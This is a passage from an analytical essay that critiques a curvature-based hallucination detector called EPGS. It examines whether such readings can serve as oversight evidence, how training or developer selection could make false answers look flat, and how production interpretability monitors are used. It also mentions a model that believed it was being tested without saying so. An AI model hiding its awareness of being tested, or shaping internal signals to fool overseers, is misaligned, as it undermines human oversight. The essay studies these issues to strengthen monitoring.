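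They blame the drop on the word-overlap method, which can mark a correct paraphrase as wrong. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't explain the results on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems with numeric answers. For Llama 2 on SVAMP, changing the labels lowered the AUROC of EPGS from 0.89 to 0.82 and moved it from first place to fifth. Judging answers by similarity in meaning can also mislabel them, because a wrong name or date can look much like the right one.

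The reference answers contain mistakes too. Llama 3 answered "GED" when asked which certificate people often earn after graduating from high school. That is wrong, because people usually take the GED instead of graduating, but the reference answer, "elementary school education certificate", is also wrong. The results for stubborn hallucinations use only the similarity labels, so we don't know whether EPGS would still come first with labels from the other method.

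TruthfulQA is a useful test because it asks about common misconceptions, which many training texts repeat. If wide support in the training data flattens the loss, EPGS should do badly on it. EPGS had an AUROC of 0.66–0.70, lower than its 0.74–0.77 on HaluEval, another hallucination benchmark. This is still clearly better than guessing, so at least some popular falsehoods get high scores.

Two detectors based on the models' internal activity had AUROCs of only 0.34–0.39 on TruthfulQA, which Liew and colleagues describe as a collapse. But an AUROC below 0.5 means a detector ranks answers in the wrong order. Reversing the ranking of one of these detectors on Mistral 7B would give 0.658, the same as EPGS. EPGS still has an advantage, because an overseer would have to know in advance to reverse the other detector's ranking.

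### What the score responds to

Liew and colleagues support EPGS with a theorem. The theorem builds on their argument that a small shift in the embeddings has about the same effect as some small shift in the last block's weights.

They then assume that the loss on the answer is at a minimum, where the clean gradient is zero. If the noise is equivalent to a small weight change ν, the noisy gradient is about Hν. Its length is therefore at most the top eigenvalue of H times the length of ν, so a long noisy gradient suggests high curvature. A short one doesn't prove that the loss is flat, because ν may point in a direction of low curvature.

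The score doesn't fit the theorem. If the clean gradient were zero, every answer would score zero, however sharp the loss, because the clean gradient's length is a factor in the score. The theorem also concerns the length of the noisy gradient, while the score uses only that gradient's direction. If noise changed the gradient from (3, 4) to (30, 40), the gradient would be ten times as long, but the score would be zero.

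To connect direction with sharpness, Liew and colleagues argue that noise shifts the gradient a long way in a sharp region. Because the gradient has so many dimensions, they expect this shift to be roughly perpendicular to the clean gradient. If it is exactly perpendicular, the score depends only on the length of the clean gradient, G, and the length of the shift, D:

S = G × (1 − G / √(G² + D²)).

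For a given amount of noise, D should be larger where the loss is sharper. The table shows what happens when we double D or G.

| Clean gradient, G | Shift, D | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.61 |

With a small shift, doubling D almost quadruples the score, so the score responds strongly to sharpness. With a large shift, doubling D raises the score by only about 5%, while doubling G raises it by almost 80%. The score then mostly measures how steep the loss is at the current weights rather than its curvature.

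The shift is probably large in practice. If a model gives "Christopher Nolan" a probability of 0.97 and noise makes the question unreadable, that probability may fall almost to zero. The model's error on the name would then rise from 0.03 to nearly 1, and the gradient can grow with it.

### Noise that drowns out the question

In Liew and colleagues' paper, the noise added at the default setting is 8.5 times as long as the original embeddings in Llama 2, 14 times in Llama 3 and 47 times in Mistral. In a summary for general readers, however, they describe the method as adding "a tiny amount of artificial noise".

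Adding a random vector 14 times as long as the original turns it about 86 degrees, nearly a right angle. Models of this type rescale each token's numbers to a standard size before a layer uses them, so the extra length disappears and little of the question remains. The test therefore doesn't measure the loss near the question. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *The Uncanny Valley*, also note that changes to inputs relate nonlinearly to changes to weights, so an equivalence that holds for small noise may not hold for noise this large.

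Liew and colleagues tried other amounts of noise. These are the AUROCs for Llama 2:

| Noise setting | Length compared with the embeddings | TriviaQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.085 times | 0.775 | 0.785 | 0.757 |
| 0.01 | 0.85 times | 0.764 | 0.738 | 0.746 |
| 0.1 (default) | 8.5 times | 0.763 | 0.692 | 0.695 |
| 1 | 85 times | 0.756 | 0.798 | 0.779 |

They write that performance varies by less than 2%. That is true for TriviaQA, but AUROC on SQuAD varies by more than 10 points. The default was the worst setting for SQuAD and Natural Questions, so they evidently didn't choose it to improve their results.

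They conclude that sharpness is a large-scale feature of the loss, and that the flat regions around facts are wide enough to absorb even this much noise. But if EPGS were detecting the shape of the loss around a question, it should work best with the smallest noise, and on two of the three datasets it worked best when the noise was 85 times as long as the embeddings. A simpler explanation is that much of the signal comes from the clean gradient, which doesn't depend on the noise.

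Another experiment fits this explanation. Liew and colleagues added irrelevant text to the question, such as "I just drank a coffee," instead of noise. On TriviaQA, this gave AUROCs of 0.760 for Llama 2 and 0.809 for Llama 3, compared with 0.763 and 0.813 for noise. Randomly switching off parts of the model also gave similar results. They treat that similarity as proof that disturbing the input is equivalent to disturbing the weights, but it is weak evidence because irrelevant text works about as well.

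Some of these numbers may also be wrong. The results for adding "Please answer this:" match those for noise to four decimal places in all six comparisons, which is very unlikely for two different methods. An obvious test is also missing, which is to use the length of the clean gradient alone. If that worked as well as EPGS, neither the noise nor the appeal to curvature would be needed.

The small-noise results are more promising. At a setting of 0.001, the noise is small in Llama 2, and EPGS still achieved AUROCs of 0.76–0.78. By the formula above, the score should depend most on sharpness when the noise is this small, so future tests should start there.

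### Embeddings are weights too

In one reply to the rescaling problem, Liew and colleagues argue that EPGS disturbs the input, not the weights, and that an answer isn't robust if it changes when its input changes slightly. But the score still depends on how the last block's weights are scaled. The noise also has a scaling problem, because embeddings are weights too. An embedding is a list of numbers that the model stores for a token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts those numbers like any other weights.

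In models like Llama 2, an engineer can multiply by ten all the embeddings and all the weights whose outputs are added to the numbers passed between layers. Each layer rescales those numbers to a standard size before using them, so the model's outputs stay the same, apart from a tiny difference caused by a constant that prevents division by zero. But noise of 0.1 is now a tenth as large relative to the embeddings as it was before.

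Relative to the embeddings, the same noise setting is more than five times as large in Mistral as in Llama 2. Within Llama 2, cutting the noise to a tenth raised the AUROC on SQuAD from 0.69 to 0.74, so the relative size of the noise affects which answers score highest. Setting the noise to a fixed percentage of the embeddings' length would remove the dependence on that length, but not the dependence on the last block's weights.

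The appeal to robustness also conflicts with the definition of a stubborn hallucination. Liew and colleagues define it as a false answer for which the model's output barely changes when the embeddings shift slightly, and they say that well-learned facts have the same property. Stubborn hallucinations therefore can't differ from facts by being less robust to small input changes.

### The Hessian check and confidence

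Liew and colleagues also measured curvature directly. They took 50 facts and 50 stubborn hallucinations from Llama 3 8B's answers to TriviaQA, all with a probability above 80%, and estimated the top eigenvalue for each. On average, the eigenvalue was 2.5 times as large for the hallucinations as for the facts. Across the 100 answers, its correlation with EPGS was 0.855.

This test is the strongest part of the paper's case because it doesn't depend on how EPGS works. The curvature estimates may be rough, since they come from 15 rounds of a method that can take hundreds to converge. More seriously, confidence has a large effect on curvature, and it can still vary a lot among answers above 80%.

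The effect is easiest to calculate for the model's last layer, which multiplies its list of features, h, by a row of weights for each token to get that token's score. Suppose that only two tokens are plausible, and that the model gives its answer a probability of p and the alternative 1 − p. The Hessian of the loss with respect to the two scores is p(1 − p) times a table with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The top eigenvalue of that table is 2, so the top eigenvalue with respect to the layer's weights is

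2 × p(1 − p) × ‖h‖².

With more than two plausible tokens, the 2 becomes a number between 1 and 2. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is true.

| Probability of the answer | p(1 − p) | Compared with a probability of 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.160 | 5.5 times |
| 0.92 | 0.074 | 2.5 times |
| 0.97 | 0.029 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.3 times |

If the facts had a probability of about 0.97 and the hallucinations about 0.92, the hallucinations would be 2.5 times as sharp from the difference in probability alone. Both probabilities are well above the 0.8 cutoff. For weights in earlier layers, curvature also depends on how strongly those weights affect the scores, but it still shrinks toward zero as the probability approaches 1.

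Confidence could also explain why EPGS correlates with the top eigenvalue. The length of the clean gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − p. If answers differed only in confidence, and their probabilities ranged evenly from 0.8 to 1, this length would have a correlation above 0.99 with the top eigenvalue. The observed correlation of 0.855 could therefore arise if EPGS and the eigenvalue both mainly reflected confidence, with some variation from other causes.

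The published results don't exclude this explanation. Liew and colleagues don't report the average probability for each group, but they do report length-normalized entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is while producing its answers. It had an AUROC of 0.54–0.66 in the six tests on stubborn hallucinations, so the models were usually somewhat less certain when they were wrong, even after the filtering.

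EPGS did better than the entropy measure in all six tests, but the comparison isn't quite fair because EPGS uses only the name in the answer, while the entropy measure covers every word, including easy ones such as "the" and "was". A fairer baseline would be the probability of the name itself. On unfiltered Natural Questions, applying EPGS to Llama 2's whole answer lowered its AUROC from 0.695 to 0.613, below entropy's 0.672. With Llama 3, though, EPGS beat all the other detectors even without isolating the name.

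The best evidence against the confidence explanation comes from gradients in the output layer, where confidence has the most direct effect. If EPGS measured only confidence, it should work about as well with these gradients as with those from the last block. But its AUROC was 7 to 31 points lower across the 12 model-dataset pairs, and for Llama 2 on SQuAD it was close to chance. The last block's gradients therefore probably contain some information beyond confidence. This isn't conclusive, because the angle between the clean and noisy gradients may also behave differently in the output layer. It also doesn't show that the extra information is about curvature.

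The most useful control would be to pair each false answer with a true one to which the model gives the same probability, and check whether the false one is still sharper. Liew and colleagues already had the probabilities, because they used them to select the 100 answers. As a quick check, they could divide each eigenvalue by p(1 − p) and see how much of the 2.5-fold difference remains.

The result matters to an overseer even if EPGS detects errors well. If EPGS works mainly through confidence, the overseer could read the probability of the name directly, without computing gradients or adding noise. On TriviaQA with Llama 2, EPGS took 263 seconds, while entropy-based detectors took 123 seconds. A high EPGS score would also show only that the model was slightly less sure, not that it had memorized a falsehood. Liew and colleagues accept that EPGS may flag rare facts, and consider such caution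 desirable when the stakes are high.

### Confident errors in flat regions

Confident errors can be flat. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Walter and colleagues found that these inputs often lie in large, flat regions where the network is confidently wrong. An overseer who took flatness as a sign of knowledge would trust these wrong answers.

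Flatness doesn't prevent such errors because it protects a network only near the inputs where it was measured. To stay robust over a wider area, a network needs a loss that curves sharply as inputs move away from ordinary data.

These results show that confident errors can be flat. They also link flatness to confidence, as the calculation for the last layer does. They don't show how often ordinary false answers are flat, because attackers choose adversarial examples deliberately.

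### Other ways to disturb a model

If knowledge is robust and errors are fragile, other kinds of disturbance should separate them too. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) added noise to the activations in roughly the top third of a model's layers. This is close to changing the weights directly, since it is much like shifting the biases in those layers. They sampled ten answers to each question, with different noise for each, and measured how much the answers disagreed.

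Compared with ordinary sampling, the noise raised AUROC by 2 to 7 points on the mathematics problems in GSM8K, but by at most 1.9 points on TriviaQA, and by only 0.02 points there for one of the six models. If false answers to factual questions were much more fragile than true ones, we would expect a larger gain on TriviaQA. Liu and colleagues suggest that noise helps more in mathematics because uncertainty builds up over many steps of reasoning. Their method measures disagreement between answers, not curvature, so it could miss a sharp answer if the noise was too weak to change it.

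Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, used the idea of stability from the study of physical systems. They trained a classifier on a model's internal activity to predict whether the model's answer was right, and penalized the classifier if it became more confident as they disturbed the model more. On TriviaQA with Llama 3 8B, its area under the precision–recall curve was 86.5, compared with 78.8 for an ordinary probe. This measure depends on how common right answers are, so we can't compare these scores with AUROCs.

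The improvement is weak evidence about whether facts are stable. Training forced the classifier's confidence to fall as the disturbance grew, so the drop isn't a finding about the language model. Removing the disturbed examples from training lowered the score for Llama 3 to 82.4, but slightly raised the scores for two of the other three language models. The classifier also did much worse on unfamiliar questions. With Llama 3, it scored 67.1 on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, when Luan and colleagues trained it on that dataset, and 53.5 when they trained it on TriviaQA instead.

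Gradients can help detect errors even without a perturbation. In *Grad Detect*, Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026) calculated the gradient that would make a model more likely to reply "Sure" or "Unfortunately" to a question. They compared its direction in each layer with average directions from questions the model had answered correctly or incorrectly. A classifier trained on these comparisons had an AUROC of 0.78–0.86 across 11 models and was 3 to 8 percentage points more accurate than confidence-based methods.

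Kamat and colleagues' method ignores the length of the gradient, so the shorter gradients of confident answers can't explain why it works. This suggests that gradients contain information beyond the model's confidence. But the method doesn't measure curvature, and the classifier may have learned which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong.

*AURORA* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) presents a related detector, which predicts how far one training step on an answer would rotate a model's weight matrices. Zhang, Zhang and Zheng developed it after they trained Qwen3 8B separately on hallucinated and correct answers and found that the hallucinated ones rotated the weights more. Confidence could contribute to this difference too, because training on an answer to which the model assigns low probability produces larger gradients.

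The clearest test of fragility is to remove words from a question. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a model that was asked which musician recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. The model wrongly chose Clapton. They suggest that it associated the record label so strongly with Clapton that it failed to use the clue about the All-Stars.

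They replaced the embeddings of one keyword at a time with an average embedding and measured how much the model's preference between two candidate answers changed. The average change was 0.453 for 454 wrong answers and 0.500 for 612 right ones, so wrong answers were, if anything, slightly less fragile. This counts against the broader idea that errors are easier to disturb. It doesn't refute the claim about curvature, because removing a keyword is a larger and more meaningful change than adding a little noise.

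Tong and colleagues got much better results by looking at how the model's preference changed after they removed a keyword. If a misleading keyword had caused an error, removing it often shifted the model toward the right answer. If the original answer was right, removing the keyword that supported it usually left the model undecided. A classifier trained on these patterns reached an AUROC of 0.949 on TriviaQA and 0.910 on questions about scientists where separate tests had shown that the model knew the relevant facts. Without that restriction, its AUROC on the questions about scientists fell to 0.794. The direction of the shift in the model's preference, rather than its size, distinguished errors from correct answers.

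## When a curvature reading counts as oversight evidence

A score can detect confident errors better than chance and still be a poor reason to believe any particular answer. An overseer has to know how much one reading should change their confidence in an answer. Under the fifth premise, the reading must also stay valid once people rely on it.

### What one reading is worth

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio. For an overseer looking for errors, it is

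(probability of the reading if the answer is false) / (probability of the reading if the answer is true).

If the ratio is 1, the overseer learns nothing from the reading. Otherwise, they multiply the odds that the answer is false by the ratio. If one in ten confident answers is false, those odds start at 1 to 9. A reading with a ratio of 3 raises them to 3 to 9, which is a 25% chance.

An AUROC determines this ratio only if we also know how the scores are distributed. For example, the best AUROC that Liew and colleagues reported for their sharpness score, EPGS, on confident errors was 0.78. If the scores of true and false answers follow normal curves of equal width, the average false answer scores 1.09 standard deviations above the average true one.

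Suppose an overseer flags the sharpest answers, with the cutoff set so that 5% of true answers are flagged. That cutoff is 1.64 standard deviations above the average true answer but only 0.55 above the average false one, so it catches 29% of false answers. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.29 / 0.05, or 5.8.

An overseer could instead accept only the flattest answers, with a cutoff that lets 5% of false answers pass. The table shows both rules for 1,000 confident answers, 100 of them false.

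| Group of answers | True | False | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as sharp | 45 | 29 | 39% |
| Not flagged | 855 | 71 | 7.7% |
| Accepted as very flat | 261 | 5 | 1.9% |

Under the stricter rule, a much smaller share of the accepted answers is false, but the rule accepts only 29% of the true ones. If the result were 0.70, the lowest of the six EPGS results on confident errors, flagging answers at the same false-alarm rate would catch 18% of errors, and 29% of the flagged answers would be false.

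Most individual readings are weaker evidence than a flag. A reading equal to the average for false answers has a likelihood ratio of 1.8, which raises the chance of an error from 10% to 17%. A reading equal to the average for true answers lowers the chance from 10% to about 6%.

The share of confident answers that are false matters as much as the curvature reading. If that share were 1%, a flagged answer would be false 5.5% of the time, and if it were 50%, a flagged answer would be false 85% of the time. An overseer who doesn't know roughly how often a model is confidently wrong can't turn a curvature reading into a probability that an answer is false.

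Real scores may not follow normal curves, but an overseer can set a cutoff without assuming they do. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, start with a calibration set of questions that the model answers correctly. They count how many of those questions score at least as high as the new question. If 20 out of 999 do, the p-value is (1 + 20) / (1 + 999), or 2.1%, which is low enough to flag the answer at a 5% false-alarm rate. They used scores based on a model's outputs, but the calculation works for any score.

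With enough calibration data, this method keeps the false-alarm rate below the chosen level with high probability if the new questions resemble the calibration questions. It doesn't guarantee that the score will catch many errors. Setting the stricter cutoff the same way would require a collection of confident errors, which are more varied than right answers and harder to gather.

### Choosing what to check and vouching for an answer

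A reading is useful for triage if it helps people decide which answers to check first. Checking 74 of the 1,000 answers at random would find about seven errors on average, while checking the 74 flagged answers would find 29. Most of the flagged answers are true, but a false alarm wastes only the time it takes to look up the answer. The reading doesn't have to measure curvature, as long as it helps people find errors in a reasonable amount of time.

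When a reading is meant to show that a model knows a claim, nobody checks the answer afterwards, so any false answer that is accepted does damage. An overseer might want no more than one accepted answer in a thousand to be false. If 10% of answers are false to begin with, true answers must be about 111 times as likely to be accepted as false ones. With the same two normal curves, a cutoff strict enough to achieve this would accept only about one true answer in 5,000.

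Even this assumes that every kind of error tends to be sharper than the truth. Suppose a fifth of the errors are misconceptions with the same distribution of curvature as true answers. A stricter cutoff then removes the same proportion of misconceptions as of true answers, so the share of false answers cannot fall below 20 / 920, or about 2.2%.

An answer can also be stable for reasons other than knowledge. Luan and colleagues, who study how disturbances affect a model's internal activity, describe a "stable unknown" region where a model consistently declines to answer. They place hallucinations mainly in the unstable region between what a model knows and what it doesn't. Their scheme has no separate region for stable false answers, which an overseer most needs to distinguish from knowledge.

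### How the ratio can collapse

A score's likelihood ratio is specific to the models and questions it was measured on, and it can change with a new model even if the score still ranks answers equally well. Suppose every answer from the new model, true or false, scores one standard deviation lower than before. The AUROC is still 0.78, but a cutoff that used to let 5% of errors pass now lets 26% pass, and the share of accepted answers that are false rises from 1.9% to 4.1%. An overseer would have to recalibrate the cutoff using answers from the new model that are already known to be true or false.

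The ranking may get worse too. Li and colleagues found that existing hallucination scores varied widely in quality between models and datasets. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a comparison of 16 detectors, also reports large differences between tasks and between models.

A new kind of question can bring a different kind of error. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked two models over 12,000 factual questions each and divided the wrong answers into two groups. A model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace has probably made an associated error, because many texts mention Obama and Chicago together. A model that invents a birthplace for somebody it knows nothing about has made an unassociated error. To separate the two, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the question. If this changed the model's predictions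 more than it did on average for right answers, they counted the error as associated.

For Llama 3 8B, existing detectors had AUROCs of 0.86–0.93 on unassociated errors but only 0.48–0.69 on associated ones. Associated errors made up 16% of all errors, so a detector that scored 0.9 on unassociated errors and 0.6 on associated ones would score 0.85 overall. Someone who saw only the overall figure could easily miss the weakness on associated errors. The share of associated errors also varied with the subject's popularity, from about 1% of errors on the least popular subjects to 29% on the most popular.

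Cheang and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a model's internal activity mainly reflects whether it is recalling something, regardless of whether what it recalls is true. They didn't test curvature, but it may have the same problem. Liew and colleagues expect facts to have low curvature because many varied texts support them, and many varied texts also support the association between Obama and Chicago.

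Training can also change flatness without changing what a model knows. Suppose a model chooses between two plausible tokens and gives its answer a probability of 0.9. Doubling all the weights in its last layer doubles the gap between the two tokens' scores and raises that probability to 0.988. The curvature with respect to those weights falls by a factor of 7.5. The model still ranks its answers in the same order on every question, but its false answers now look much flatter. Ordinary training that makes a model more confident could have a similar effect, and sharpness-aware minimization is designed to lower curvature.

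Internal signals other than curvature can also change meaning during training. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the chat models built from them. Probes for ordinary truth and falsehood generalized to sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, substantially better in the base models than in the chat models. Chat training had apparently changed how the models represented this kind of falsehood, even though nobody was trying to defeat a probe.

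Developers have more reason to change a reading once a release depends on it. Engineers who try many training recipes will tend to keep those that produce flat answers, even if they don't know why the answers became flatter. They could also penalize sharpness on the kinds of questions the overseer asks. Either practice would weaken the link between flatness and knowledge, even if no one meant to deceive. In general, if someone can change a reading without changing the model's behavior, that reading alone cannot support a claim by a party with an interest in the result.

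### Checks before relying on a reading

An overseer should carry out five checks before treating curvature as evidence, and should decide in advance what would count as failure.

| Check | Result that would count against the reading |
|---|---|
| Rescale the weights without changing any output, then measure again | Answers cross the cutoff or change order |
| Compare true and false answers that the model gives with equal confidence | The false answers are no longer sharper |
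| Compare true and false answers that appear equally often in training text | The false answers are no longer sharper |
| Include implanted falsehoods and popular misconceptions | They look as flat as true claims |
| Fix every setting, then test models that played no part in choosing the settings | The likelihood ratio at the fixed cutoff falls close to 1 |

To run the rescaling check, an overseer could make ten copies of a model with different scales in its attention heads and gated layers, confirm that the copies' outputs match, and count how many of the curvature test's answers change. The overseer should pick the scales at random, because a developer could choose scales that leave those answers unchanged. Passing the check shows only that a reading is stable under the kinds of change the overseer tried.

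Matching on confidence keeps an overseer from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose that 60% of false answers and 20% of true ones have a probability of about 0.85, and that the rest have a probability of about 0.97. Suppose also that, whether true or false, 50% of the less confident answers look sharp, compared with 5% of the more confident ones. Overall, 32% of false answers and 14% of true ones look sharp, so false answers are about 2.3 times as likely to look sharp.

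Confidence alone has a ratio of 3 for an answer with a probability of 0.85, and the sharp reading adds nothing. An overseer who multiplied the two ratios would put the chance of an error at 43%, when it is 25%. Counting the same evidence twice in this way is a serious risk with EPGS, because small differences in confidence could explain much of its success.

Frequency needs a separate check because repetition can change a model's answers. Tong and colleagues continued training three models on facts about 50 pairs of fictional people, and varied how often the text linked a shared fact to each person in a pair. The greater the imbalance, the more the models favoured the person linked to the fact more often. Their measure of this preference rose from 0.013 to 0.564 in one model but only from 0.002 to 0.064 in another.

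Researchers usually can't count every text that a commercial model has seen, so Cheang and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to estimate how familiar a subject was. A closer comparison would keep both the subject and the answer the same. For example, Obama taught law in Chicago but wasn't born there. If a model answers "Chicago" both when asked where he taught law and when asked where he was born, neither his fame nor the length of the city's name can explain why one answer is sharper. The overseer would still need to check that the model is similarly confident in both answers, and ideally that training texts make both statements about equally often.

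Implanting claims gives researchers more control. They could use Slocum and colleagues' method to train separate copies of a model on matching documents about two equally plausible events, one real and one invented, both dated after the model's original training data ended. We should expect similar curvature for both, as in the example of Indonesia and BRICS, so flatness would probably fail this check.

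The test should include popular misconceptions because ordinary training text supports them. Results on these claims should be reported separately, since a good average could hide a failure on them.

The final check also needs enough answers. When Liew and colleagues measured curvature directly, they used 50 true answers, and 5% of 50 is two or three. A cutoff based on so few answers could change a lot in a new sample. With 1,000 true answers, 5% is 50, and chance would typically change that count by about seven. The overseer should then apply the fixed cutoff to models from other developers, without adjusting the layer, the amount of noise or anything else after seeing the results.

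### What curvature adds to other evidence

An overseer who can only query a model can repeat a question or reword it and compare the answers. In *OpenHalDet*, agreement between sampled answers was a strong practical signal, while models' stated confidence matched the truth poorly. Rewording the question also catches answers that depend on one phrasing. But a model that has learned a misconception can repeat it in any wording. Curvature would be most valuable for these consistent errors, if it could distinguish them from facts in which the model is equally confident.

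Probes of internal activity are a stronger rival. In *OpenHalDet*, methods that use a model's internal states performed best, though their success depended on how they represented those states. But probes must be trained on labelled examples and often pick up something other than truth. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They sampled answers from three small models, added "True" or "False" after each answer, and trained probes to tell whether the added word was correct. They balanced the examples so that a probe couldn't succeed by relying on other cues, such as wrong answers tending to be longer.

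Bhandari and colleagues trained these probes only on TriviaQA. The probes' AUROCs were 0.69–0.76 on new TriviaQA questions, 0.68–0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57–0.68 on PopQA. On HaluEval and PopQA, the probes beat conventional ones in five of six tests. The PopQA results are hard to interpret because models often asked which person or place the question meant, and the scoring counted those replies as wrong. Still, removing the misleading cues evidently helped, though it didn't make the probes reliable on every dataset.

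Some probes do much worse than guessing. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that classified simple statements almost perfectly, even when they read only a model's early layers. In some of those layers, the AUROC fell to about zero once the statements contained "not", so the probes labelled true statements false and false ones true. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports an AUROC of about 0.28 when a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying was tested on ordinary truth and falsehood. Training on every kind of example together worked well on all of them, so an overseer should train on varied examples and test on kinds of question left out of training.

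One advantage of curvature is that EPGS can rank answers without learning from labelled examples, though the overseer still needs some labelled answers to set a cutoff and estimate the likelihood ratio. Gradients may contain useful information that EPGS doesn't extract. Kamat and colleagues' gradient classifier had AUROCs of 0.80–0.86 on both PopQA and TruthfulQA, while EPGS reached only 0.66–0.70 on TruthfulQA. The two studies used different models and different ways of marking answers, so the gap is only suggestive. Kamat and colleagues also found that over 97% of the useful signal was in the last five layers, which would allow a version that uses less compute.

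Questions about a claim's consequences test something closer to knowledge than either probes or curvature do. An overseer can ask them without access to the weights, and the answers can expose a belief that the model holds only in some settings. In work by Slocum and colleagues, one model used a false inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but called the law false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

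But many of their implanted falsehoods passed these tests, so consistent answers show that a model believes a claim, but only a source outside the model can show whether the claim is true. Tong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by sorting errors by cause. Checking whether samples disagree suits errors from unstable reasoning, and removing keywords suits errors from a misleading clue. Where the model has learned something false, they recommend checking its answer against outside evidence.

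Curvature is worth adding to these methods only if it catches errors that they miss. Liew and colleagues compared EPGS with other detectors one at a time, so their results show which detector works best alone but not how much a combination would improve detection. Li and colleagues' method can combine several scores while limiting false alarms, but each additional score makes the thresholds stricter. With one score and a 5% limit on false alarms, the overseer flags any p-value up to 5%. With two scores, one p-value has to be below 1.7% or both below 3.3%, ignoring a small safety margin.

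Adding a second score without evidence that it helps can make a detector worse. If the first score has an AUROC of 0.78 and the second is pure noise, the combination catches about 17% of errors, compared with 29% for the first score alone. The false-alarm rate falls only from 5% to 3.3%.

### How developers use internal signals now

AI companies already use some internal signals to monitor their models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic runs monitors in production based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. They aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey expects the need for them to grow because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs and written reasoning may reveal fewer problems.

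*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, the natural language autoencoder, which is built from two copies of a language model. One copy describes internal activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked important findings with other methods. They used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

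In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Smith and seven colleagues describe how Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks toward solving specific safety problems, with experiments to measure progress. By the same standard, curvature would have to beat simpler methods on a task that overseers have.

The tools Lindsey describes inspect activity that a model produces anyway as it answers. EPGS also needs gradients, so it takes extra computation and access to the weights. Liew and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out models that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface. An outside auditor of such a model would have to get access to the weights or trust the developer's measurements. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new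 and that their effectiveness and limits are "poorly understood". An auditor who has to accept a developer's curvature readings should therefore also ask for the results of the rescaling and matching checks.
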